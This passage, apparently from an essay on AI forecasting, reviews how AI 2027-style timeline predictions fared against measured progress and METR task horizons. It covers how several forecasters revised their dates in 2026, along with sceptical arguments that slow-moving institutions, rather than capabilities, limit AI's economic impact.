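The last row comes from Todd and others at the AI Futures Project, who concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The number depends on how the predictions are weighted, and a simple average gives 75%. At 65% of the pace, progress takes about 1.5 times as long. The scenario's 2027 events, which were due to begin 21 months after publication, would then begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. The group expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay these events by roughly another year.

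A forecast can therefore be mostly right even when one of its dates is wrong. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdko on LessWrong took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours the following spring. The published curve also contained an error. The 80% horizon had grown at 66% of the pace that curve predicted, but it was slightly ahead of a typical run of the original forecasting model.

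The forecasts lengthened during 2025, then shortened in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if its developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which alone removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

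The choice of required horizon is a serious weakness of the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. The update added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but its dates hardly changed.

METR's study of Anthropic greatly changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By that they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers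 than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

The new forecast relies heavily on one report, much of which outsiders cannot read. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and asks why forecasters needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Revising a forecast sharply after a single report carries some of the same risk as declaring a plateau after a single release.

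### Fast capability growth and slow institutions

The best sceptical argument about AI's near-term effects is that people and organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that this will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument does not depend on any current failure. It builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet.

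Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a new drug needs four years of discovery and six years of trials, and AI halves the discovery time every year. The total falls from 10 years to 8, then 7, then 6.5, but it can't fall below 6 unless trials get shorter. Discovery keeps speeding up exponentially, yet each improvement saves patients less time. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat the length of trials as fixed, and want research into how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

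They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that software can check and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This part of their case is about capability, so better models could overturn it, and they plan to repeat the test regularly. Their argument about institutions would hold even if the agents' papers became excellent.

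Economic data so far fit the critics' view. Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026, even though AI companies' revenue had grown faster than most forecasters expected. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, which is less than 0.1% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would still be below 1% of today's output after two years but would reach about 7% after four. Small effects now are therefore compatible with rapid growth, though they don't show that the growth will last.

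The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) explains the modest effects differently. He argues that large companies have not rebuilt their work around AI because the models lack basic abilities that human workers have, such as learning on the job (continual learning). He disagrees that, even if AI progress stopped, the systems of 2025 would transform the economy far more than the internet did. Observer takes the opposite view, that organisations and labour markets would need more than a decade to absorb the present models even if no new ones appeared.

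The two explanations predict similar effects now but different ones later. If the main obstacle is missing abilities, the economy could change quickly once developers add them, but if it is institutions, even much better models will spread gradually.

Institutions are least likely to slow AI research inside AI companies. A hospital needs a regulator's approval to use a new drug, but Anthropic can assign more of its research to its agents whenever it chooses. AI capability could therefore grow faster than exponentially inside a few companies while most of the economy changes slowly.
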